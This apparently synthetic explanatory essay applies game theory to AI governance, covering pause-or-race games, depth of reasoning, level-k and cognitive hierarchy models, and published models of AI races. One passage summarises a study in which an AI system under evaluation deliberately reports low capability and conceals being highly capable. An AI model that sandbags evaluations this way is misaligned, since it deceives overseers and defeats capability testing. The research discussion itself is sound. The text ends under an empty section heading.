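# Testing whether predictions in AI governance games survive wrong beliefs about how deeply others reason

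## Games, beliefs and depth of reasoning

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies and states should control AI development, use games to predict when developers will race one another, when they will hold back, and when a party to an agreement will cheat. Most of these models assume that every player works out its best action, expects its rivals to do the same, expects them to expect this, and so on without end. Real players stop after a limited number of these steps, and they have to guess how many steps their rivals take, which they can get wrong.

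Beliefs about how deeply others reason matter unusually much in AI development. Only a few companies and states are involved, so one player's misjudgement is not averaged out as it might be in a market with thousands of traders. A decision such as joining a pause may come up only once or twice, so players get little practice. In *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, Strzalecki (2014) discusses an experiment whose subjects at first behaved like shallow reasoners but moved toward the standard prediction as they repeated the game. He suggests that limits on reasoning matter most in new games. Developers also keep their capabilities secret. AI systems may advise the players or act for them, and these systems may not reason to the same depth as people.

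### The pause game

In the pause game, an invented example with invented numbers, two developers, A and B, each have a model nearly ready. Without seeing the other's choice, each must either release its model now (race) or delay it for more safety testing (pause). If both pause, each earns 10. A developer that pauses while its rival races earns 0. A developer that races earns 12 if its rival pauses and 6 if its rival races, minus a private cost of racing, which is its expected loss from accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. Each developer's cost is 1, 3 or 4, and each knows its own cost but not the other's.

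| Developer's action | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, at any cost | 10 | 0 |
| Race, at cost 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Race, at cost 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Race, at cost 4 | 8 | 2 |

A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. At cost 1, racing is a dominant action, meaning it is the best response to every belief. It earns 11 rather than 10 if the rival pauses, and 5 rather than 0 if the rival races. At cost 3 or 4, a developer wants to match its rival. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival racing and c its own cost. Pausing then earns 10(1 − p) on average and racing earns 12 − 6p − c, so pausing is better when p is below (c − 2)/4. The developer's threshold belief is the value of p at which its best response changes, which is 1/4 at cost 3 and 1/2 at cost 4.

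Because neither developer knows the other's payoffs, this is a game of incomplete information. Such games once looked intractable because A must guess B's cost, B's guess about A's cost, B's guess about A's guess, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi solved this problem in 1967–68. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, he gave each player a type, which consists of its private information and its beliefs about the others, and a short list of types then generates all these guesses. In the pause game, we assume that every developer believes its rival has cost 1 with probability 0.3, cost 3 with probability 0.3 and cost 4 with probability 0.4, and that all this is common knowledge.

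A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a plan that assigns an action to every type of every player, such that each type's action is a best response to the other players' plans given that type's beliefs. The pause game has exactly one such equilibrium, in which every type races. Two developers with cost 4 get 2 each in this equilibrium, although they could have had 10 each.

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* analyses a similar game, in which two players with private types decide whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every type would prefer that neither side arm, but there is a small probability that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does. They found conditions under which an arms race occurs with probability one in the only equilibrium. In the working-paper version, they attribute this to a "multiplier effect". Their result concerns doubt about payoffs, and they make no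 claim about how many steps players reason.

### From one step to endless steps

The multiplier in the pause game works in rounds. Racing is dominant for a developer with cost 1, so any developer faces a racing rival with probability at least 0.3. That exceeds the threshold of 0.25 at cost 3, so a developer with cost 3 races too. The probability is then at least 0.6, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5 at cost 4, so the last type, a developer with cost 4, also races.

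Game theorists find the rationalizable actions in a finite game by removing every action that is never a best response, then repeating this on the smaller game until there is nothing left to remove. Each round requires a further assumption. The first requires only that a developer is rational, meaning that it plays a best response to its own beliefs. The second requires it to believe that its rival is rational, and the third requires it to believe that its rival believes the developer is rational. Players have common belief in rationality when everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on without end. Players who are rational and have this common belief choose only rationalizable actions, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory. "Belief" here means assigning probability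 1, which is a strong requirement.

Even common belief in rationality may do little to narrow the prediction. If the probabilities of the three costs are changed to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a rival with cost 1 still races, but a 0.1 chance of facing one is too low to rule out pausing for anyone else, so the elimination stops after one round. Common belief in rationality is then compatible with an equilibrium in which developers with costs 3 and 4 pause, and with another in which everyone races.

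A's belief about what B will do is a first-order belief. A's belief about B's beliefs is a higher-order belief, as is A's belief about what B believes A believes. Higher-order beliefs quickly become complicated. Even if the world has only two possible states, a first-order belief about them is a number between 0 and 1, while a second-order belief is a probability distribution over the states and all such numbers. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) proves that, for any finite game, there is a unique smallest description of types that keeps only what is needed to compute repeated best replies. The pause game is an extreme case, because A's beliefs about B's mind affect A's choice only through which side of the threshold p falls on.

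Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that a player carries out before choosing. Strzalecki formalises it as a bound: a player with bound k can work out best responses to best responses at most k times. A developer with cost 4 needs three rounds to conclude that it should race. Suppose it stops after two, and expects a rival to pause wherever it has not deduced otherwise. It has worked out that a rival with cost 1 will race, so it sets p at 0.3, finds this below 0.5, and pauses. (What a player expects where its deductions run out is an assumption in its own right, and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, the two standard accounts of limited reasoning, make it explicitly.)

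Strzalecki distinguishes a player's own bound on depth of reasoning from its beliefs about other players' bounds, and finds that behaviour depends mostly on the beliefs. Raising a player's bound without changing its beliefs leaves its behaviour the same, while changing its beliefs at a fixed bound may alter it. For example, a developer capable of a hundred steps of reasoning will still pause at cost 4 if it is sure that its rival takes only one.

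A player may stop reasoning because it is unable to go further, or because its beliefs make going further pointless. *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024) models players who stop because of their beliefs and have no limit on their ability, and shows that in one-shot games they generically make the same choices as players in the cognitive hierarchy model. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone why a player stopped. Depth, as defined above, counts the steps taken, whatever the reason for stopping.

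### Three mistakes about a rival

A misspecified belief gives no weight, or badly wrong weight, to how the other players really behave or reason. With the original probabilities and a cost of 4 for A, the standard prediction is that A races, but an observer sees A pause. B reasons without limit, expects A to do the same, and races, so A earns 0 when racing would have earned 2. At least three different errors could have led A to pause.

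A may have made a payoff mistake. It thinks low costs are rare, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and assumes everyone agrees. It expects the equilibrium in which only a rival with cost 1 races, so its p is 0.1.

Alternatively, A has the costs right but makes a rationality mistake. It thinks B's board has a 60% chance of honouring an old public pledge to delay, whatever the payoffs, and that B will race otherwise, so its p is 0.4.

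A may instead be mistaken about depth. It knows the distribution of costs and is certain that B plays a best response, but it believes that B reasons only one step and assumes A will pause. A therefore expects B to race only at cost 1, and A's p is 0.3.

All three values are below 0.5, so A pauses in every case. An audit of B's costs might correct the payoff mistake but not the other two. When A sees B race, it cannot tell whether B has a cost of 1, has a cost of 4 and has reasoned three steps, or is a committed racer (a player that never stops developing, whatever the others do).

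The usual tools handle only part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that players in a Bayesian game are uncertain about payoffs and about one another's beliefs about payoffs, but by convention they never consider that an opponent might choose irrationally. Most such models also assume a common prior, meaning that all players' beliefs derive from one shared distribution, which rules out many plain errors about the game itself.

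*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption of a common prior. In its running example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The human can see the true capability, which is high with probability 0.1, and wants to deploy the system only if the report is true. The system wants to be deployed, but it mistakes the exercise for a test of dangerous capabilities, in which the human sees only the report and will deploy only a weak system. In the true game, honest reporting and deployment of honest systems form an equilibrium. In the game the system believes in, always reporting low capability is part of an equilibrium. The likely result is that a highly capable system reports low capability and isn't deployed, which is an equilibrium of neither game. This happens because the system is wrong about both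 the human's payoffs and what the human can observe, and it doesn't require either player to be irrational or to reason shallowly.

Rationality mistakes and depth mistakes are harder to tell apart, because both limit how many steps of "I think that you think" a player takes. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, give the example of two executives who can spend as much effort as they like on an important decision. If one has seen the other act in ways that no sensible belief could explain, she may refuse to bet on his rationality, and thinking harder will not remove her doubt. High stakes may therefore deepen reasoning that was shallow for lack of effort, but not necessarily reasoning that was limited by this kind of doubt.

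The same authors show how much a little doubt can matter. In one of their games, Bob has a dominant action. Ann chooses between U, which pays her 0 if Bob takes that action and 10 if he doesn't, and D, which pays her 10 if he does and x if he doesn't, where x is less than 10. If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she plays D whatever x is. Otherwise, the payoffs imply that D is better only when her probability that he is rational exceeds (10 − x)/(20 − x). This threshold is 50% at x = 0 and 90% at x = −80.

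People may depart from the standard prediction because they doubt one another's rationality or because they cannot reason any further. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* (Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2023) tests between these explanations using only people's choices. In the simplest version, two players face a pair of games. The second game relabels the first player's actions and leaves the second player's payoffs unchanged. If the second player thinks the first has no method for choosing, he repeats his action because nothing relevant has changed. If he is certain that she is rational, he picks the actions that survive repeated elimination. If he does neither, but changes his action in a way that fits her having some method, he has reasoned about her thinking without being sure that she is rational. The experiment used larger games built on this idea, and at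 least 60% of subjects departed from common belief in rationality for reasons other than limited ability. The subjects were not AI developers, but the result is a good reason not to attribute every departure from the standard prediction to shallow reasoning.

### Three senses in which a prediction can survive

If a player holds a misspecified belief, "the prediction survives" may mean that the player still takes the predicted action, that the joint outcome (the result a policymaker cares about) is unchanged, or that the player's regret is small. Regret is the payoff the player loses by acting on the wrong belief instead of the right one.

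If the outcome is the full list of everyone's actions, a prediction of it survives wrong beliefs only when the prediction of every action does. The prediction of a single action can survive even when the prediction of the full list does not. Suppose A has cost 1 and B has cost 4. A races whatever it believes, so no error about B can upset a prediction about A. B's choice still depends on B's beliefs, so there can be one early release or two. Policymakers often care about a coarser outcome, such as whether any under-tested model reaches the public. A's early release settles that outcome, whatever B believes or does.

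A wrong belief can change a player's action and greatly change the outcome even when the player's regret is small. Suppose a developer with cost 3 faces a rival that races with probability 0.3. The developer earns 7.2 on average by racing and 7 by pausing. If it wrongly puts that probability at 0.1, it will pause, which lowers its average payoff by 0.2. But a rival that has paused earns 10 if the developer also pauses and 0 if the developer races. A test that measured only the mistaken player's regret would miss this effect on the rival.

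A small average loss can include large losses in rare cases. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* uses a small number, ε, for the gap between a player's true payoffs and those in the model, and warns that even a small gap leaves room for people who occasionally earn far less than they might. This happens in the evaluation example of Foxabbott and colleagues, where the AI system gets a payoff of 1 if deployed and −1 if not. Its mistaken policy of always reporting low capability does no harm in the 90% of cases where capability really is low, so its average payoff falls only from 1 to 0.8. The whole loss comes from the other 10% of cases, where the system is highly capable and conceals it.

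## Writing down the game and finding what its prediction rests on

Whether a prediction survives a wrong belief depends on exactly what is predicted, which arguments about AI races often leave unclear. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, present mutual restraint on frontier AI development as the rational choice for each state. This could mean that restraint is a state's best action whatever the other does, in which case its beliefs about the other don't matter. It could mean that restraint is best for a state that expects restraint in return, in which case the outcome depends on those beliefs. Or it could mean only that both states would do better under mutual restraint than in a race, which isn't a prediction of what either will do.

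A test therefore starts with a full statement of the players, actions, payoffs, private information and timing. Timing matters because players who can watch one another and change course face a different problem from players who choose once without seeing what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for example, two firms choose how fast to advance. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. The prediction comes last. It should specify which players and types it covers, and whether they will take a particular action or would merely have no reason to abandon it.

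### Counting the rounds

The next step is to measure how much reasoning the prediction requires. This is the number of rounds of elimination it takes to leave only the predicted actions, using the same procedure as in the three-cost pause game.

If a prediction takes only one round, a player needs no belief about its rival's reasoning. Each further round adds one step of belief, starting with the belief that the rival is rational, so a prediction that takes n rounds needs n − 1 steps. The number of steps can differ between players and between types of the same player.

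All this applies to players who know only the payoffs. A developer that learns its rival's launch date from a leak can respond to it directly, however many steps of reasoning it would otherwise have needed.

### Four structures

When every player has a dominant action, one round of eliminating dominated actions is enough to predict what they will do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A player's wrong belief about how deeply its rival reasons can't make this prediction fail, though it can still fail if the analyst has the payoffs wrong or a player is irrational.

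In a coordination game, elimination stops before it reaches a prediction. In a stag hunt, for example, each player does best by racing if the other races and pausing if the other pauses. Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria, meaning that each player would lose by switching to any other action on its own. Even unlimited depth of reasoning doesn't help a player choose between them. The choice depends on whether the player's probability that the rival will race is above or below its threshold belief. That probability has to come from something other than the payoffs, such as a public commitment or the rival's past behaviour.

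Much of the argument over whether states could stop developing superintelligence is about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes critics who hold that racing is the dominant strategy even when both sides accept that it could end in catastrophe. It also cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. The two camps disagree about the payoffs, which also determine whether reassuring a rival could change what it does.

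Changing a single payoff can change a game's structure. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* gives each player a number for its hostility. If the players know each other's numbers and both numbers are high enough, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At lower levels it may be a stag hunt or a game of chicken, where each player wants to be aggressive only if the other isn't. Elimination also removes nothing in chicken, because the game has two equilibria and each favours a different player.

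Long chains of dominance work like the three-cost pause game, but with more rounds. To reach the equilibrium at the end, a player far along the chain has to trust that its rival has followed the same argument almost as far. This makes the equilibrium less secure than a dominant action, even though it is unique and can look just as secure on paper.

Finally, some games have only mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with particular probabilities. Suppose a developer hides a forbidden training run in one of two identical data centres, and an inspector has time to visit only one. If either side's choice were predictable, the other could exploit it, so in equilibrium each picks each site with probability 1/2. A developer that expects this is indifferent between the sites. But if it thinks the inspector will visit the first site with probability 0.51, it will use the second every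 time. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, and even a tiny error in a belief can change what a player does.

### A safety race with three information conditions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that later work uses as a starting point. Each of n teams has a capability x between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest x − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team earns 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. The higher µ is, the less a team can gain by lowering its safety level.

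The model predicts a level of safety, which depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case, a team chooses full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is 0 when no team knows any capabilities, 1/3 when capabilities are private and 5/12 when they are public.

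Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities increases the danger, although public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if capabilities are unknown or public, but less dangerous if capabilities are private and µ is high. In that last case, only teams with low capability take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

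These are equilibrium results, and Armstrong and colleagues make no claim about depth of reasoning, but their set-up lets us count rounds of reasoning. With the same numbers (two teams, e = 1, µ = 2) and nobody knowing any capability, a team that expects its rival to choose safety r does best by choosing (2 + r)/3. Since r can't be lower than 0, no team should choose less than 2/3. A team that expects its rival to have worked this out should choose at least 8/9, and a third round raises the minimum to 26/27.

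The elimination of dominated strategies never finishes, but each round cuts the highest possible risk of disaster to a third of what it was, so the first two or three rounds account for nearly all of the reduction. A test that only checks whether the prediction needs endless rounds of reasoning would not show how little the later rounds lower the risk.

The paper also suggests a way to reach equilibrium without such a chain. Each team might reduce its safety slightly in response to the others, then slightly more, until nobody gains by going further. This may describe a long race in which teams can see one another's precautions, but it doesn't describe a decision that teams make once, without seeing what their rivals have done.

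### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources stay the same, spreading them over more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

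In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical number, and the extra resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than that.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda argues that firms race because other firms are racing, even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

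The model also predicts that if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors will slow down too. A firm's best division of resources therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, so no single division is dominant. Solving for the equilibrium doesn't show how much reasoning it requires. An analyst would have to run the elimination separately on the model's payoffs. Elimination might close in on the equilibrium within a few rounds, as in the safety race, or take very many, or stop early and leave a wide range of speeds that firms could justify.

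### The moratorium game

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Four parameters determine the payoffs:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state earns 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does.
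- C is the cost to each state of losing control of the technology, on the same scale.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

A state that pauses has safety s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. When both states take the same action, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the racing state's safety.

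Comparing the expected payoffs of pausing and racing gives two thresholds for each state. Let L be the probability that the state would lose if both took the same action. It prefers to pause against a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1,

and it prefers to pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Safe Harmony, only a mutual pause is. Both are stable in Trust. In Subversion, the stable outcome is that the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The paper doesn't count steps of reasoning, but they can be counted using its formulas. The table gives the counts for W = 1 and σ = 0.1, first with the two states equal and then with a lead of 0.2.

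| Lead Δ | Cost C | World | Steps of belief about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | Preemption | None |
| 0 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Trust | No number is enough |
| 0 | Above 8.86 | Safe Harmony | None |
| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Preemption | One for the frontrunner, none for the laggard |
| 0.2 | 1.35 to 3.56 | Subversion | None |
| 0.2 | 3.56 to 16.38 | Safe Harmony | None for the frontrunner, one for the laggard |
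| 0.2 | Above 16.38 | Safe Harmony | None |

The prediction that both states pause can depend on different assumptions about their beliefs. Two equal states with a very high C pause whatever they think of each other. But with a lead of 0.2 and C at 10, only the frontrunner would pause regardless of what it believes about its rival. The laggard would race if it expected the frontrunner to race, so it pauses only if it believes that the frontrunner is rational and will therefore pause. The prediction then requires only one level of belief about the other state, but it fails if the laggard thinks the frontrunner is reckless.

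The table also matters for the paper's main conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest once C is high enough. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert statements, polls and government action that the perceived cost is rising. For two equal states, however, a rising C leads first into Trust, and C must increase more than fivefold before pausing becomes dominant. Throughout that range, either a moratorium or a race is stable if both states expect it. The paper states that its framework identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will choose.

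Other parameters change the width of this range. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the C at which pausing becomes dominant for equal states from 8.86 to about 2.16. Lowering W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers it to about 5.91.

In Subversion, both states have dominant actions, so correcting their beliefs about each other would not change what they do. A September 2026 column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, places a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Subversion. Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down and for export controls to hold China back. The column objects that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, and that cutting its chip supply won't end it. The formulas support this objection, because the wider the lead, the worse the laggard must think catastrophe would be before it agrees to pause.

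Both states face the same C and know each other's payoffs, so the game has no private information. Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the case where states hold different beliefs about the cost. If the states are unsure of each other's payoffs, a small chance of meeting an aggressive rival may be enough to start a long chain.

### The pause game with a continuous range of costs

The three-cost pause game has a chain of this kind, but three rounds are too few to show how a prediction weakens as reasoning gets shallower. From here on, "the pause game" means a version with a continuous range of costs, adapted from Baliga and Sjöström's arms race game. In their game, a player who builds weapons while the other does not gains µ, a player who does not build while the other does loses d, and building has a private cost c.

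The two developers choose as before, each knowing only its own cost of racing, c. The two costs are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The developers can't communicate beforehand, and no one penalises racing. The payoffs are invented, with µ = 0.05 and d = 1.05.

| Developer's action | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −1.05 |
| Race | 0.05 − c | −c |

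Let P be the probability that the rival races. Racing then earns 0.05(1 − P) − c on average and pausing earns −1.05P, so a developer races if c is below 0.05 + P. If the rival is certain to pause, only the 5% of types with c below 0.05 want to race.

The prediction is that both developers race with certainty, and no other equilibrium exists. Suppose A races when its cost is below a, and B races when its cost is below b. Because all costs are equally likely, a and b are also the probabilities that each will race. If a is less than 1, developer A must be indifferent when its cost is exactly a, so a = 0.05 + b. Then b is less than a, and therefore less than 1, so b = 0.05 + a by the same reasoning. The two equations can't both be true, so a must be 1, and so must b. Each developer then loses 0.5 on average, whereas neither would lose anything if both held back.

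Elimination reaches the same result in 20 rounds. In the first round, every type with a cost below 0.05 races, because racing is dominant for it. The rival therefore races with probability at least 0.05, so in the second round every type below 0.10 races. After n rounds, every type below 0.05n races, and the twentieth round covers the remaining types. A developer with a cost of 0.52 needs 11 rounds, or ten steps of belief about its rival, and the types with the highest costs need 19 steps. Each round adds 5% of types in this example, which keeps later calculations simple, but the chain could speed up or slow down with other distributions.

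The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that arms spirals happen partly because the actors don't understand them. But in Baliga and Sjöström's game and in the pause game, fully rational players also end up in a spiral. The race in the pause game requires unusually deep reasoning. If developers stopped after a few rounds of reasoning and assumed that everyone else would pause, they would mostly pause too.

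Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result, which they call the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the probability that a player's cost is at most c. The condition holds if F(c)d is at least c at every cost c. The game then has only one equilibrium for any µ above zero, and in it an arms race is certain. They note that elimination alone solves the game in this case. The pause game satisfies the condition because its F(c)d is 1.05c, which is never less than c.

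The theorem gives the same prediction for every positive µ, but the number of rounds of reasoning players need to reach it can vary widely. The chain takes 10 rounds if µ is 0.1 and d is 1.1, but 100 if µ is 0.01 and d is 1.01. An analyst who reports only the equilibrium leaves out this difference.

The prediction also depends on how common each cost is. Suppose high costs are more common, so that F(c) = c². Only 0.25% of types now have a dominant reason to race. Their racing gives a few others reason to race, but the elimination stops at a cost of about 0.053. Above that cost both actions are rationalizable, and the developers are back in a coordination game. Gaps between costs can also stop the elimination, as they did in the three-cost game when only 10% of developers had the lowest cost. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, in which states are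 either greedy or seek only security. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström show that the chain also depends on secrecy on both sides, and cannot take hold if one player's payoffs are common knowledge. In the pause game, suppose everyone knows B's cost and it is at least 0.10. There is then an equilibrium in which B pauses and A pauses unless its own cost is below 0.05. A 5% chance that A will race isn't enough to make B race, and A knows this. B's cost is at least 0.10 in 90% of cases, so revealing one developer's cost would usually be enough to make restraint an equilibrium. Both developers racing for certain would also remain an equilibrium.

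## Choosing a model of limited reasoning

A developer that works through three rounds of the pause game can conclude that a rival with a cost below 0.15 will race. It cannot conclude anything from those rounds about a rival with a cost of 0.6, but it needs a belief about what that rival will do before it can choose. Models of limited reasoning fill this gap with a level-0 anchor, the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason strategically. The models differ in how a player gets from the anchor to its own choice.

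### Level-k

A level-k player best-responds to the belief that the others reason exactly one step less. If s₀ is the anchor and BR means "best response to", then sₖ = BR(sₖ₋₁). Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, credit the model to Rosemarie Nagel and to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, who proposed it in the mid-1990s. Nobody has to play at level 0, which may exist only as a level-1 player's belief about its rival.

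In the pause game, a developer races if its cost is below 0.05 + P, where P is the probability that its rival races. Because every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that a level k developer races is

rₖ = 0.05 + rₖ₋₁ = r₀ + 0.05k, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose that level 0 never races. A level 1 developer then expects no race and races only if its own cost is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time. Level 2 races 10% of the time and level 3 races 15% of the time. The model does not reach the equilibrium prediction, in which everyone races, until level 20.

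Level-k is attractive partly because it is closely linked to elimination. Crawford and colleagues note that in a two-player game, a level k player's choice always survives k rounds of elimination. In the pause game, if level 0 never races, level k races at exactly those costs for which k rounds leave racing as the only option, so an analyst who has counted the rounds a prediction needs also knows the level it needs. Level-k also gives a definite answer in most games with several equilibria, where elimination gives none.

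The weak point of the level-k model is that each player is certain its rival reasons exactly one step less than it does. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (Levin and Zhang, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game of chicken. Two players who both choose Dove get 30 each, and two who both choose Hawk get nothing. If they differ, Hawk gets 70 and Dove gets 20. Against a level 0 that picks at random, level 1 plays Hawk, so level 2 plays Dove, level 3 plays Hawk, and so on. A forecast of a standoff between two states would then depend on whether each reasons an odd or an even number of steps, which an outside observer is unlikely to know.

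### Cognitive hierarchy

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player believes the others are spread over all lower levels. If f(h) is the true share of players at level h, a level k player gives level h the probability

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

A level-k player has the relative proportions of the lower levels right, but overlooks anyone who reasons as far as they do or further. The model uses the Poisson distribution for the share of players at each level, f(k) = e^(−τ)τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average number of steps. The rationale is that limits on working memory make each further step rarer. If the ratio of f(k) to f(k − 1) shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the distribution is Poisson. The suggested τ is 1.5, since values between 1 and 2 explain results from nearly 100 games. This puts 22% of players at level 0,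 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up.

In the pause game with a level 0 that never races, level 1 races 5% of the time, as before. A level 2 developer thinks its rival is at level 0 with probability 0.4 and at level 1 with probability 0.6, so its P is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and it races 8% of the time. A level 3 developer assigns probabilities of 0.276, 0.414 and 0.310 to levels 0, 1 and 2. Its P is 0.414 × 0.05 + 0.310 × 0.08, or about 0.046, and it races 9.6% of the time. Higher levels race only slightly more often, and a developer with unlimited steps would race about 10.6% of the time.

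If the population matches the model, that developer is right, because rivals race less than 6% of the time and pausing is correct for most values of the cost. A level 20 player in the level-k model would be badly wrong about the same population, because it would expect its rival to race with probability 0.95. Camerer and colleagues count this in favour of their version, in which beliefs become more accurate as players think harder, whereas in level-k they become less accurate. Their version also removes the endless alternation in Levin and Zhang's game of chicken. With τ at 1.5 and a random level 0, every level from 3 upwards plays Hawk.

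The drawback of the cognitive-hierarchy model is that it is less closely connected to elimination. A level-3 player in this model with a cost of 0.12 pauses, although three rounds of elimination rule out pausing. "Level 3" therefore means different things in the two models, and an analyst who borrows a published estimate of players' levels has to check which model produced it.

Neither model lets a player suspect that its rival is as sophisticated as itself. Levin and Zhang allow this by having a player assign probability λ to a naive rival and 1 − λ to one who reasons as it does. If naive rivals never race and both developers hold the same λ, the probability r that a developer races satisfies r = 0.05 + (1 − λ)r, so r = 0.05/λ. Everyone races if λ is 0.05 or less. At λ = 0.1, a developer races only half the time, even though it understands the game completely and is 90% sure that its rival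 does too.

### Separating ability from expectation

In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, a single number sets both how far a player can reason and how far it expects its rival to reason. To test the effect of misjudging a rival's depth, we need to vary one while holding the other fixed. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) provides a way to do this.

In their model, each step of reasoning has a cost in mental effort and a value that depends on how much the game's payoffs vary with the players' actions. A player keeps going until the next step would cost more than it is worth. It looks only one step ahead, because it cannot weigh thoughts that it has not yet had. Call the step where it stops its bound, b, and let m be the number of steps it thinks its rival would take. In the simplest case, where the player thinks both sides agree about each other's abilities, it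 plays at level

min(b, m + 1).

Alaoui and Penta wrote the model for games without private information, but the formula also applies to the pause game. Suppose A can manage 12 steps and level 0 never races. If A thinks B can manage three steps, A plays at level 4 and races 20% of the time. If A thinks B can manage 15, A plays at its own limit of 12 and races 60% of the time. Higher-order beliefs can also matter. For example, A may think B can manage six steps but that B thinks A can manage only two. A would then expect B to play at level 3, so A would play at level 4.

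Under the formula, raising the stakes for developer A to make it think harder raises A's bound, but changes A's choice only if that bound was limiting it. If A regards B as a shallow reasoner, only raising the stakes for B could change A's choice, because A would then expect B to think further. Alaoui and Penta's experiment, which varied both rewards and opponents, supported predictions of this kind.

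Later steps of reasoning need not keep getting harder, either. Alaoui and Penta allow for a player who suddenly sees the pattern and can then jump to the end. This is likely in the pause game, because anyone who has done three or four steps will notice that each adds 0.05. Developers and governments with competent advisers probably have no effective bound in a game this regular, so the level they play at depends only on their expectations of one another. For them, min(b, m + 1) is a better description than a fixed level, though an analyst has to estimate more to use it. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) found in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* that their subjects' depth changed both within and between classes of games, which is another reason for caution about fixed levels.

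*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) treats a player's depth of reasoning as part of their type, as Harsanyi treated private payoffs. An analyst can then represent a wrong belief about depth in the same form as a wrong belief about costs.

### Inferring levels during play

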